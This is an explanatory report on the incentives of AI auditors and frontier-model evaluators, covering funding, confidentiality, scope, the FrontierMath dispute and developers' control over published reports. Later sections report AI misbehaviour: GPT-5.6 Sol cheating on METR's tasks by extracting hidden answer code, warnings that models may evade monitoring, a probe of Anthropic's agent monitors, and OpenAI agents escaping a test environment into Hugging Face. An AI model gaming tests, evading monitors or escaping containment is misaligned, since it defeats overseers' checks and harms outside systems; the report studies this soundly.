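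In Schiff and colleagues' 2022 interviews, regulation was the most common motive for buying an audit, followed by reputation. Auditors mentioned the EU's AI Act most often, although it was still a proposal. Some clients called an auditor after a public scandal. An auditor in Singapore said that companies which began out of fear of the press or regulators quickly also wanted to avoid using models that weren't good enough.

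A later British market study, DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), supports the finding about reputation. It found that most users of AI assurance wanted mainly to reduce risks to their reputation. A company with that motive may still want an honest audit, but want to keep the full results private and publish only the good ones.

### Confidentiality and unpublished results

Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process. Seven linked to some documentation, and four linked to results. Several said that confidentiality agreements with clients prevented them from sharing more, although others may not have bothered to find a link. In response to a separate question, 37% said they needed to be able to publish a report but could not.

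O'Neil said auditors can't insist on publication because clients "simply won't hire me". This is the study's most direct statement that fear of losing work affects an audit's terms, but it is about publication, not the auditor's conclusions. A legal duty to publish would help because clients couldn't avoid disclosure by hiring someone else. Of all 152 respondents, 82% supported such a duty, but they were almost evenly split between publishing everything and publishing only key measurements.

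Schiff and colleagues found much the same a year later. Auditors wrote almost all their reports for the client's internal use, and had no control over whether the client published anything. One auditor suggested editing an internal report into a public version, perhaps as a "sweetener for regulators". Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, also report that companies rarely publish their internal teams' audits of particular products. According to the 2023 interviews about New York's hiring law, some clients kept audits private even though the law required publication.

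Publishing may help an auditor's reputation. When Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked respondents to name the best auditors in the field, every auditor that several respondents named had published at least one audit. But respondents may have named these auditors because theirs was the only work available to judge.

### Who decides what to test

Schiff and colleagues report that the scope was often open to negotiation throughout the audit. External auditors also hoped for further work, because many combined auditing with consulting. This hope can make an auditor more or less willing to report problems outside the agreed scope. Suppose a firm is testing a chatbot for bias and finds that it reveals customers' addresses. The firm may keep quiet to avoid annoying the client, or it may report the leak because it also sells privacy advice.

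An audit can be narrow without pressure from the client. Clients often asked for the tests they expected regulators to require, which helps explain why auditors concentrated on bias, privacy and explainability. Auditors also had few agreed standards they could use to argue for broader audits. In 2021, only 7% used a standard framework and set of tools for the whole audit, and one internal auditor told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that there were "literally no standards". ISO has since published a management standard for AI, but in September 2025 DSIT still described technical standards for AI systems and their assurance as developing.

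Ojewale and colleagues report more direct interference. An interviewee at a university said the organisation under audit had unduly restricted the audit's scope, and one at a civil society group said a target had blocked publication. The researchers don't say who paid for either audit, so these cases show that an organisation can interfere with an audit of itself, but not that paying for the audit gave it that power. Another civil society auditor complained that companies usually let in only people "willing to say nice things" about the technology.

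### Missing data

The 2021 survey does not clearly show that auditors with a contract get better access than outsiders. Among contractors, 58% said they lacked necessary access to data or technical parts of the system, compared with 50% of auditors who had no contract with the target. The groups were so small that this gap could have disappeared if two people had answered differently. No internal auditor reported lacking necessary access.

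In 2022, auditors told Schiff and colleagues that thorough testing depended on whether the client could and would share its models and data. Access was still a problem in DSIT's 2025 roadmap, though DSIT partly cites earlier research and doesn't say how many auditors reported it. DSIT suggests that clients may be protecting commercial secrets, prioritising product delivery or unaware of how risky their systems are. Some also don't store the information in a form they can easily share, so gaps in the records an auditor receives may not be deliberate.

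Some auditors preferred to work from outside the company. A journalist told Ojewale and colleagues that inside access "can actually be a trap" because the company controls what the auditor sees. The journalist preferred to study a system's outputs, which are what affect people. Auditors who work this way don't depend on the company's goodwill, but they can face legal risks, such as accusations of breaking a platform's terms of service by collecting data automatically.

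An internal auditor said their team had another source of independence because it had built the organisation's infrastructure for testing algorithms. Colleagues who disliked a result couldn't easily ask someone else to repeat the test. An outside firm rarely has this advantage if its client can replace it the next year.

### Ignored advice and useful fixes

Four in five auditors in the 2021 survey had recommended changes that nobody implemented. A single rejected recommendation would be enough for an auditor to be counted, so the problem may be less serious than it sounds. The most common unmet need in the survey was a commitment from the audited organisation to fix problems by a set date, which 65% of auditors lacked.

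Other auditors described changes they had achieved by working with clients. One American auditor told Schiff and colleagues it was satisfying to remove 20 inputs from a client's model, adjust its settings and greatly reduce the disparity between groups. Another got data scientists to explain their work to the compliance team. Many auditors had no formal measure of a successful audit, but said an audit mattered most when the client adopted their recommendations and improved how it managed AI.

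Auditors who cooperate with a client can give help that an outsider testing only the finished product rarely can, but this cooperation creates a self-review threat, meaning that auditors may end up judging their own work. In some cases, auditors built their own versions of a client's model and let the client choose the balance between accuracy and fairness.

### Accounting firms and their subcontractors

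*Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024) is based on legislation, companies' replies to consultations and audit firms' advertising, and includes no interviews. It was published in June, before the first platform audit reports.

Terzis and colleagues expect pressure to reach even firms that have no contract with the platform. For example, an accounting firm might hire a small specialist to examine a recommender system. The specialist wants more work from the accounting firm, which wants the platform to renew its contract. The specialist may therefore soften a criticism, or the accounting firm may leave it out of the final report. The platform has to check that the specialist is independent, but may have to rely on what the accounting firm tells it. This account of the incentives is plausible, but Terzis and colleagues give no example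 of it happening.

They also doubted that a Big Four firm would readily publish a negative report on Meta's or Google's recommender systems. In the first platform audits, EY did give Google's services negative overall opinions, but it declined to give assurance on the design and operation of YouTube's algorithms. They expected auditors to use a clause about matters they "could not" audit to avoid difficult questions about society. Auditors reached no conclusion on many duties, but the reasons they gave were mostly Commission investigations or missing evidence.

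Terzis and colleagues also point out that a platform may have a good reason to guard its information, since its auditor may work for a competitor. They suggest making auditors list every document they asked for and did not get. Readers could then see what information the auditors lacked, whatever the reason.

### How reliable the auditors' accounts are

People with strong opinions were probably more likely to take part. The Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against harm from AI, advertised the 2021 survey in its newsletter, and its readers may be unusually critical of companies. In 2022, two-thirds of the people Schiff and colleagues invited did not give an interview, and auditors with the most restrictive contracts may have been among them.

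Auditors can safely complain that clients withhold data, but admitting that they softened a finding could ruin their business. Neither Costanza-Chock and colleagues nor Ojewale and colleagues quote anyone who admits this, but that is little evidence that it doesn't happen. Schiff and colleagues also let participants remove sensitive passages from their interviews. Auditors have a commercial interest in some of their answers. In the 2021 survey, 95% of respondents wanted the law to require audits, which would bring auditors more work.

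The studies are hard to compare over time because the job of AI auditor has no settled definition. Schiff and colleagues included people who coordinated audits and companies that sold software for them, while Costanza-Chock and colleagues counted journalists who investigated algorithms. A change between 2021 and 2022 could reflect these differences rather than a change in clients' behavior. The studies also aren't fully independent. Deborah Raji co-wrote the 2021 survey, Ojewale and colleagues' study and *AI auditing*. Researchers who recruit through their own contacts may also reach some of the same people.

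### What clients say

Researchers have asked clients far less about how they deal with auditors. For DSIT's 2024 market study, researchers surveyed 1,347 business leaders in seven industries and interviewed 30 senior leaders, mainly about what they knew and wanted. Only 44% felt comfortable demonstrating that their AI systems complied with existing British rules. Most (94%) were familiar with performance testing, but fewer knew of bias audits (62%) or red teaming (35%), in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Some clients may ask for a narrow audit because they don't know what else to request.

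*Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2024) is a case study of the drug company AstraZeneca, whose staff answered questions about the constraints they faced and how strict audits should be. Two of the main difficulties were deciding what the audit should cover and applying the same standards across a decentralised company. Such a company may limit an audit's scope because its departments can't agree, rather than to hide a fault.

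The British study estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance, including 225 AI developers and 84 specialist companies. Most of the specialists were small, which makes them more likely to depend on a few clients for their fees. Clients may also have more providers to choose from than before. In the related market for AI security, DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* cites a 2025 study that counted 66 providers and a 2026 study that counted 111.

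Clients checking someone else's product have different incentives from those checking their own. In *Growing the UK's AI assurance market in defence and security*, the trade association techUK says that defence buyers want assurance partly to assess AI suppliers' claims. A defence ministry that pays for a lenient report may end up with a system that fails in use. However, the ministry may be unable to give its auditor information that only the supplier holds.

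A British consortium is now working on some of these problems. DSIT has asked it to draft a code of ethics for AI assurance and work out what information auditors need from clients. BCS, the professional body for IT, chairs the consortium, according to techUK's *One year on*, and techUK leads its industry group, which includes assurance firms and companies that use AI (techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*). The code will be voluntary, so a client could avoid it by hiring an auditor who hasn't adopted it.

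## Who pays the outside evaluators of frontier AI models?

Two prominent evaluators of frontier models have opposite payment policies. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do on their own, refuses fees from the companies whose models it tests. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive the people using or overseeing them, generally asks the companies to pay the market price. Both can test unreleased models only if the developers give them access. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) says frontier companies largely control who conducts the tests, who pays, and what the public learns.

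### How much testing outsiders do

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, is the broadest study of this market. It lists every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards and matches each one to its evaluator and that evaluator's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. The same outside groups recur across developers in the remaining 166 or so. In some cases, a developer funds a group that helps evaluate its models.

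A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources supplies much of the money, and the researchers found that the funding is more concentrated than chance alone would produce. This may just be because few donors know the field well, but a change in one donor's priorities could still affect several evaluators at once.

The mapping relies on what evaluators and funders disclose, so it misses payments that neither side mentions. Because it starts from system cards, it also leaves out tests that developers didn't cite there. The 68% figure counts a quick benchmark run the same as a month-long investigation, so it doesn't measure how much of the work was internal. The mapping shows where some of the money comes from, but not whether it changed any results.

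### Why METR refuses fees

METR gets most of its funding from donations. Its donors include the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the British government's AI Security Institute. It also earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office. METR names these donors on its main page but does not list the amounts there. It also sorts information about its funding into confidentiality levels, from public to highly restricted (METR, 2026), so outsiders may not know of every donor.

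METR's founder, Beth Barnes, says part of its job is to judge developers' arguments that their own models are safe. METR says independent funding helps keep its research accurate and lets it choose the most promising questions.

METR has tightened its rule on donations from AI developers' employees. Barnes once wrote that METR was open to them if the donors were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR now says in *Why donate?* that it cannot accept donations "made by or at the direction of" frontier company employees. The words "at the direction of" matter because an employee could otherwise give through a charitable fund.

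METR gives up a lot of potential money to stay independent. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* reports that AI company employees often earn high hundreds of thousands of dollars, and sometimes millions, and have pledged to donate much of it. Barnes says METR competes with those companies for researchers and that fundraising limits its hiring to some degree. An evaluator that turns down such money may therefore have fewer people to do the testing.

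METR accepts free use of developers' models, which it describes as "significant free tokens" (tokens are the units of text that developers charge for). According to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens, but it takes no compensation for its evaluations. OpenAI, however, counts credits for using its models as compensation, so METR is being compensated by OpenAI's definition.

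Free tokens are still less of a temptation than cash. METR can't pay salaries with them, and if it had to buy them, donors' money would go to the companies it was testing. But METR also uses them for research and engineering, and Barnes wrote that several developers gave it free access even when it was not running an evaluation. If a developer withdrew free tokens worth $2 million a year at list prices, METR would have to raise the money or do less research. Barnes listed free access among the ways METR was "not immune from conflicting incentives".

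Twelve of the 15 evaluation reports METR lists came from partnerships with developers. The other three had no company involvement and covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. Anyone can download many of those developers' models, so an evaluator can test them without permission.

### Why Apollo charges

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid fairly and that the field should model itself on larger, established industries. Apollo leaves open whether other ways of funding evaluations may become promising once the field has matured. In the meantime, it sets conditions on the money:

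- Its pay can't depend on the outcome of the work.
- It takes no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate.
- Staff with a financial interest in an organisation sit out that organisation's evaluation.
- It refuses work that would misrepresent its research.

Another argument for charging developers is that if donors pay for a $300,000 evaluation of a model worth billions, they subsidise a company that could easily have afforded it. Epoch AI, a research group that also works for developers, charges at least as much as industry consultants for this reason.

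The rule against separate grants prevents a developer from paying a modest fee for an evaluation and then rewarding a favorable report with a large research grant. But Apollo's published norms don't limit how much of its income can come from one developer.

The recusal rule as published would bar a researcher with Anthropic shares from testing Claude but allow them to test an OpenAI model, even though a damaging report on OpenAI might help Anthropic.

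| | METR | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| Fees for evaluations | Refuses them | Generally asks for fair market value |
| Other money from developers | Refuses it | No separate grants or investments |
| Free model use | Accepts it, and uses it for research too | Not covered in the published norms |
| Donations from developers' employees | Refuses them | Not covered in the published norms |
| Conflicts of interest | Reduces them where possible and discloses the rest in its reports | Recuses staff with a financial interest |

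After a critical report, METR could lose early access to a developer's next model, and Apollo could lose its fees as well.

### Commercial testers and government institutes

Brundage and colleagues describe a small field. Besides METR and Apollo, they name SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and Irregular, a security company backed by venture capital. OpenAI used SecureBio's virology test on GPT-5, and Irregular published an assessment of the same model.

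OpenAI does not say which of its outside assessors accept payment, or how much they get. The assessors may not be free to say either, because an excerpt from one of OpenAI's contracts makes its terms confidential. Readers of a system card therefore often can't tell whether an outside test was paid work.

Taxpayers fund the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Developers can't cut these bodies' budgets after a critical report, but both bodies still rely on developers for early access to models. OpenAI lists its work with them separately from its third-party assessments and does not say whether it gives the two bodies free use of its models.

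### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

Epoch AI worked with more than 60 mathematicians to build FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for comparing models. When it announced the benchmark in November 2024, leading models solved less than 2% of the problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved just over 25%.

The same day, a new version of the FrontierMath paper thanked OpenAI for its support. The four earlier versions had not mentioned the company. In a post on the forum LessWrong titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a contractor on the project then complained that many of the contributing mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's involvement. Fortune (2025) covered the story in January.

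Epoch AI described its agreement with OpenAI in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. It had approached several potential funders before OpenAI commissioned 300 problems. OpenAI owned all of them and could see the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems, which Epoch AI planned to withhold. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. OpenAI, unlike its competitors, could therefore practise on most of the benchmark.

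The contract also required Epoch AI to get OpenAI's permission before publicly disclosing OpenAI's involvement. Epoch AI asked for permission before the November announcement but received it only shortly before OpenAI announced o3. Even then, Epoch AI did not explain who owned the problems or who could see the solutions.

The contract limited what Epoch AI could tell the mathematicians, but it did allow Epoch AI to say that an AI company was paying. Epoch AI told only some of them. Tamay Besiroglu, its associate director, apologised and said that it "should have negotiated harder" for the right to be open with them.

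Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, but The Decoder reported that this agreement was only verbal. Critics wanted it in writing. Some added that a promise not to train on the problems was inadequate, because OpenAI could still use them to choose between versions of a model.

Suppose a developer tests ten versions of a model on 250 problems, and each version would solve 20% of such problems on average. The standard error, which measures how much chance affects each score, is:

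√[p(1 − p) ÷ n] = √[0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 250] ≈ 2.5 percentage points

If chance affects each version's score independently, the highest of the ten scores will average about 24%, even though the versions are equally good. The developer can then announce 24% without having trained on a single problem. Testing the chosen version on new problems removes this advantage, but with only 50 problems the standard error is about 5.7 points, so the new test could easily miss a four-point exaggeration. Fifty withheld problems are much better for detecting a model that has memorised the answers.

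That check did not yet exist when the dispute broke out. Besiroglu's first comments suggested that it did, but Epoch AI's lead mathematician said the group was still developing the withheld set and had not independently verified OpenAI's 25%, though the mathematician personally believed the score was legitimate. In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the publicly released version of o3, which solved about 10% of the problems. Epoch AI cautioned that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different selection of problems, so the lower result does not show that the December score was false.

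Some commenters on the forum objected to the secrecy, rather than to OpenAI's money or even its access to the answers. People had contributed problems believing that no developer would see them. The episode is direct evidence that a funder controlled when the public learned of its role. There is no direct evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems or that its money affected how Epoch AI scored any model.

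Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to tell the public without being asked. Its *Funders* page now lists paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, including a 2026 audit of FrontierMath's data for OpenAI. Epoch AI says it seeks full editorial independence over anything it can publish. The page doesn't list what each company paid and may omit engagements worth less than $30,000.

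### Donors who invest in developers

An evaluator can refuse company money and still depend on people who own part of the company. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. He gave Epoch AI $600,000 in January 2025 and is the main funder behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommendations have brought donations to METR. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supplies much of the money for the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, also invested in the 2021 round. So did Eric Schmidt, a founder of Schmidt Sciences, which has supported both Epoch AI and METR.

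These donors may have since sold their stakes or given them away, and they don't necessarily want lenient reports, since several have spent heavily on research into AI's dangers. But METR's public rule on donations mentions only employees, so as worded it would bar a donation from an employee with $1 million in Anthropic shares but not from an outside investor with $1 billion.

Epoch AI depends heavily on one donor, Coefficient Giving, which has supplied about $47.8 million (about 96%) of the roughly $50 million in donations whose amounts Epoch AI lists. These figures exclude client fees, but losing Coefficient Giving would probably hurt Epoch AI far more than losing OpenAI.

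The Substack essay *Who Funds the Watchdogs* focuses on Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the organisation now called Coefficient Giving. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic in January 2025. The essay argues that AI safety has none of the safeguards that apply when a drug company funds the institute evaluating its drugs, such as required disclosures and independent review boards. This claim overlooks the voluntary policies of METR, Apollo and Epoch AI, though nobody outside those groups enforces them.

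Karnofsky was also a main author, with three others, of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which METR reviewed. METR does not name Coefficient Giving among its supporters, so we can infer little about METR's finances from Karnofsky's connection to Coefficient Giving. The connection matters more for Epoch AI, which received most of its money from Coefficient Giving after Karnofsky had joined Anthropic. But a personal connection does not show that Anthropic influenced a grant or that a grant influenced Epoch AI's work.

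### Staff and shares

People also move between developers and evaluators. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before founding METR (METR, *Beth Barnes*). Former employees may keep shares in a developer, and evaluators who hope to work for a developer may not want to embarrass it. Apollo's recusal rule covers such shares, but its published norms don't mention job negotiations.

Barnes argues that METR needs people who understand the latest safety research, because developers' arguments increasingly depend on details of how they train their models. Many of those people have worked for a developer or could get a job at one. A ban on hiring them would remove much of the expertise that makes an outside evaluation useful.

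Equity stakes are harder to avoid among developers' own staff, who run most of the evaluations. Critics object that people who judge whether a model is safe shouldn't stand to lose a lot of money if they find it unsafe. But paying safety staff much less than their colleagues could push good researchers into other work.

Epoch AI invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks as part of a diversified portfolio. It reasons that these investments will pay off in the scenarios where its work matters most. If AI advances quickly, Epoch AI will have more money to study it. However, the investments also give it a small financial interest in the success of an industry it measures.

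### Pressure from safety donors

Funding from donors who worry about AI can put the opposite pressure on evaluators from a developer's fee. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, notes that many prominent evaluators share funders with policy groups that campaign for governments to use evaluations in regulation, which would give the evaluators more work. Leicht also thinks evaluators get more media attention for alarming findings about what a model can do. Developers may welcome some of these findings, since a report that a model is dangerously good at hacking also advertises how capable it is.

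METR's published work includes both criticism and reassurance, so it doesn't suggest that donors are simply paying for alarming findings. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which Anthropic had the right to veto, METR found significant weaknesses in Anthropic's reasoning about Claude Opus 4.6, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's own misbehaviour was very low, though not negligible.

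Leicht suggests that for-profit companies run evaluations and that separate organizations, such as government institutes and civil society groups, hire them. Making evaluators commercial would not be enough by itself. For example, Dan Hendrycks helped draft SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, while he was involved with Gray Swan, a for-profit evaluation company. Leicht says that the conflict of interest was eventually resolved but that the bill had already lost political support because of it. The institutes and civil society groups would also need enough money to hire evaluators, or developers would still be the evaluators' main customers.

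## How much do developers control what evaluators test, see and publish?

METR takes no fee from developers for its evaluations, but it can test an unreleased model only on the developer's terms. The developer decides which version METR can use, for how long and with what background information, and usually reviews the report before METR publishes it. METR describes these terms in its reports, so outsiders can see how much control the developer had.

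### Who decides what to test

Developers choose when to bring in outsiders and how deeply to involve them, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the companies' own account of their practice. They may ask outsiders to check existing tests, test the model with their own methods, or supply expertise the company lacks. An evaluator who only re-runs a developer's biology questions may catch a scoring error, while one who designs the test might also notice that the questions measured textbook knowledge rather than the ability to make a weapon.

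OpenAI describes its independent evaluations as open-ended and says outside teams use their own methods to assess a particular capability. For GPT-5, it arranged tests of long-horizon autonomy, scheming, deception, hacking and the ability to plan laboratory work.

A narrow scope can also reflect the evaluator's priorities. METR's June 2026 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol focused on what the model could do rather than how it tended to behave, because METR considered capability the more important limit on catastrophic risk from current models.

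If a developer keeps training a model after outside tests, the results may not describe the version it releases. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, but METR's (2026) observations in the system card dated from 23 September and concerned a snapshot that METR elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early". By November, METR had learned much more about Anthropic's use of AI, and it referred readers to a newer assessment.

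### What evaluators can see

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into model access, information about the model, and time. It combines the first two into three levels.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: prompts and answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
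| AL2 | Grey-box: some internal data, such as the probabilities behind each word | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: all of the internal workings, and the ability to train the model further | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

How much evaluators learn from black-box access depends partly on which version of the model they test and whether they can see its written reasoning. If a model with safeguards refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, the evaluator can't tell whether it could have answered correctly. Testing a version without safeguards can settle that. The written reasoning also helps, because it may show whether a poor score came from refusal, confusion or lack of ability.

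Time limits affect rare behaviour most. If a model does something dangerous in one run out of 1,000, an evaluator with time for 500 runs has a 39% chance of seeing it at least once:

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

With 3,000 runs, the chance rises to 95%. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. A year later, METR had ten business days to evaluate each of two Claude models.

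Information from the developer can matter more than the evaluator's own tests. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 through an API, a programming interface for sending prompts and receiving answers, and received only "a small amount" of further information. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. In September, Anthropic gave METR scores for Mythos 5.1 on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR (2026) based its assessment mainly on this material and used its own tests as a supplement.

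As models become too capable for outsiders' tests to measure, evaluators have to rely more on evidence the developer selects. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators often can't verify this evidence.

### METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI gave METR quite good access to GPT-5.6 Sol. It supplied the final version, a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards, the model's raw reasoning, a set-up guide for outside assessors, and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. This was still black-box access, but with more information than Charnock and colleagues assume at their lowest access level.

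METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. But METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted attempts that involved cheating.

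| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR's tasks can measure reliably |

METR did not regard any of these figures as robust. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Errors in those scores, or a favourable selection of them, could have affected the conclusion, although there is no sign of either.

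OpenAI also told METR about incidents of the model misbehaving inside the company. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported them, since this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse behaviour. But METR warned that future models might learn to evade monitoring, and that an ordinary pre-release test could not rule this out.

METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve its post. The two sides had an informal understanding that the teams would check for confidential information, not conclusions about safety. METR says the review did not lead it to change its conclusions, takeaways or tone, or to make any other changes it considered problematic.

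METR could freely publish anything that depended only on public information, but it warned readers that OpenAI "would have had the legal right to block" conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. If METR had decided, after reading about the internal incidents, that OpenAI could not control the model, OpenAI could have stopped it from saying so, whatever their informal understanding. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

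METR's statement is good evidence that OpenAI's review did not change this report's conclusions, because METR saw both versions and volunteered the unflattering legal detail. It can't rule out an effect on the first draft, since evaluators may write more cautiously when they know a company's lawyers will read it.

### How the terms vary

OpenAI's terms had changed little a year later, in August 2025, when it also reviewed METR's report on GPT-5. Lucas Sato of METR later listed what METR had redacted: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report METR gave OpenAI on 1 August. Sato said the redactions did not affect METR's conclusions or tone. In November 2025, METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under the same kind of agreement, and again needed OpenAI's approval to publish.

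Anthropic had a more direct role in the wording of METR's text on Claude Opus 5.5. METR wrote a first draft under an unpaid agreement, Anthropic could "review and edit the text", and METR signed off on the version that appeared in the system card (METR, 2026). METR could refuse a misleading edit, but readers can't tell which sentences in that version came from Anthropic.

The same system card shows how a developer's summary can make outside testing sound broader than it was. METR asked whether AI had dramatically accelerated Anthropic's research, or would now do so. It said it was not trying to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the company's own finding, which includes a specific measure (no sustained doubling of the pace of development because of AI), and adds that external testing "produced findings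 consistent with this determination". That may well be true, but a hurried reader could think outsiders had checked the threshold.

METR also reviews Anthropic's own reports on the risks from its models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic gave METR far more information for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), published two weeks later.

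| METR's work | Developer's power over the text | What METR says happened |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Review before publication | Three kinds of redaction, with no effect on conclusions |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Approval required | No change to conclusions or tone |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Review and editing | METR signed off on the final text |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October 2026 | Veto over publication, and redaction of any part | No redactions or changed conclusions; small changes to wording and method |
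| Assessment of AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Redaction of any non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

METR has published criticism under such terms. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, and wrote that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could have redacted non-public information from the November review, but METR's disagreement appeared in the first line of the summary.

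### More access, more redactions

Under the November terms, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR says it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

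The limits of this arrangement are easier to see than those of a veto, which a developer may be able to use without leaving a trace. But readers still have to trust METR's reading of evidence they can't see. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure what to make of it.

A few weeks earlier, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) had objected to this kind of reliance. Researchers haven't agreed on how to measure whether an advanced model might escape human control, and developers rarely make claims precise enough for outsiders to verify. Cotra argues that standards can't develop if the public has to rely on "opaque judgment". Readers can trust a financial auditor's summary partly because the profession agrees on what counts as a correct account. An evaluator of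 a frontier model may have to invent the test and interpret an ambiguous result, so other researchers need to see the evidence to be able to disagree.

Redactions do less harm when the evaluator can compare the redacted text with the original. In 2025, Anthropic showed METR both versions of a draft of its first report on the risk of sabotage by its models, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). This let METR judge whether the public version left out anything important. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no company made redactions important to the report's conclusions except where noted.

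### What other evaluation reports disclose

METR is unusual in describing its terms. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on frontier models from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside groups. It scored each report 0, 1 or 2 for how fully the report described various features of the evaluation, but did not judge the quality of the tests.

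The 20 reports averaged 1.25 for explaining what they evaluated and 1.15 for explaining how they evaluated it. They averaged only 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for the integrity of the process, which includes how the evaluators were chosen and paid. Seven reports described the access or resources available to evaluators, none of them comprehensively. No report gave criteria for when its findings would become out of date, such as after a certain amount of further training.

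Only three reports, all from developers, mentioned selection, conflicts of interest or contracts. They mostly described arrangements with people hired to provide a human comparison for the model. The seven reports in the sample by METR, Apollo Research and government institutes all scored 0 for integrity, so readers could not tell from them whether the evaluators had conflicts of interest.

The sample is small and the scoring is coarse. The sample also predates METR's recent practice, and METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol would surely score above 0 on both access and integrity. Staufer and colleagues propose that every evaluation include an "audit card" listing such details and the reasons for them. A card would make selective reporting easier to spot but couldn't give an evaluator access that the developer had refused.

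Interviewees said the gaps arise partly because evaluators often work in a rush and some think the technical details are enough to show quality. Official guidance rarely calls for more. Of 21 laws, standards and company policies, eight called for reports to disclose matters of integrity and only two called for disclosure of access.

### Working inside the company

Evaluators can see much more if they work in the developer's offices. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this the first assessment of its kind at a frontier developer.

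The second followed a security incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August. They couldn't query the model involved, so they couldn't test whether it would behave the same way again. They also had no direct access to relevant data about OpenAI's infrastructure. They had so much material to review that they delegated substantial parts of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. METR published its findings in August.

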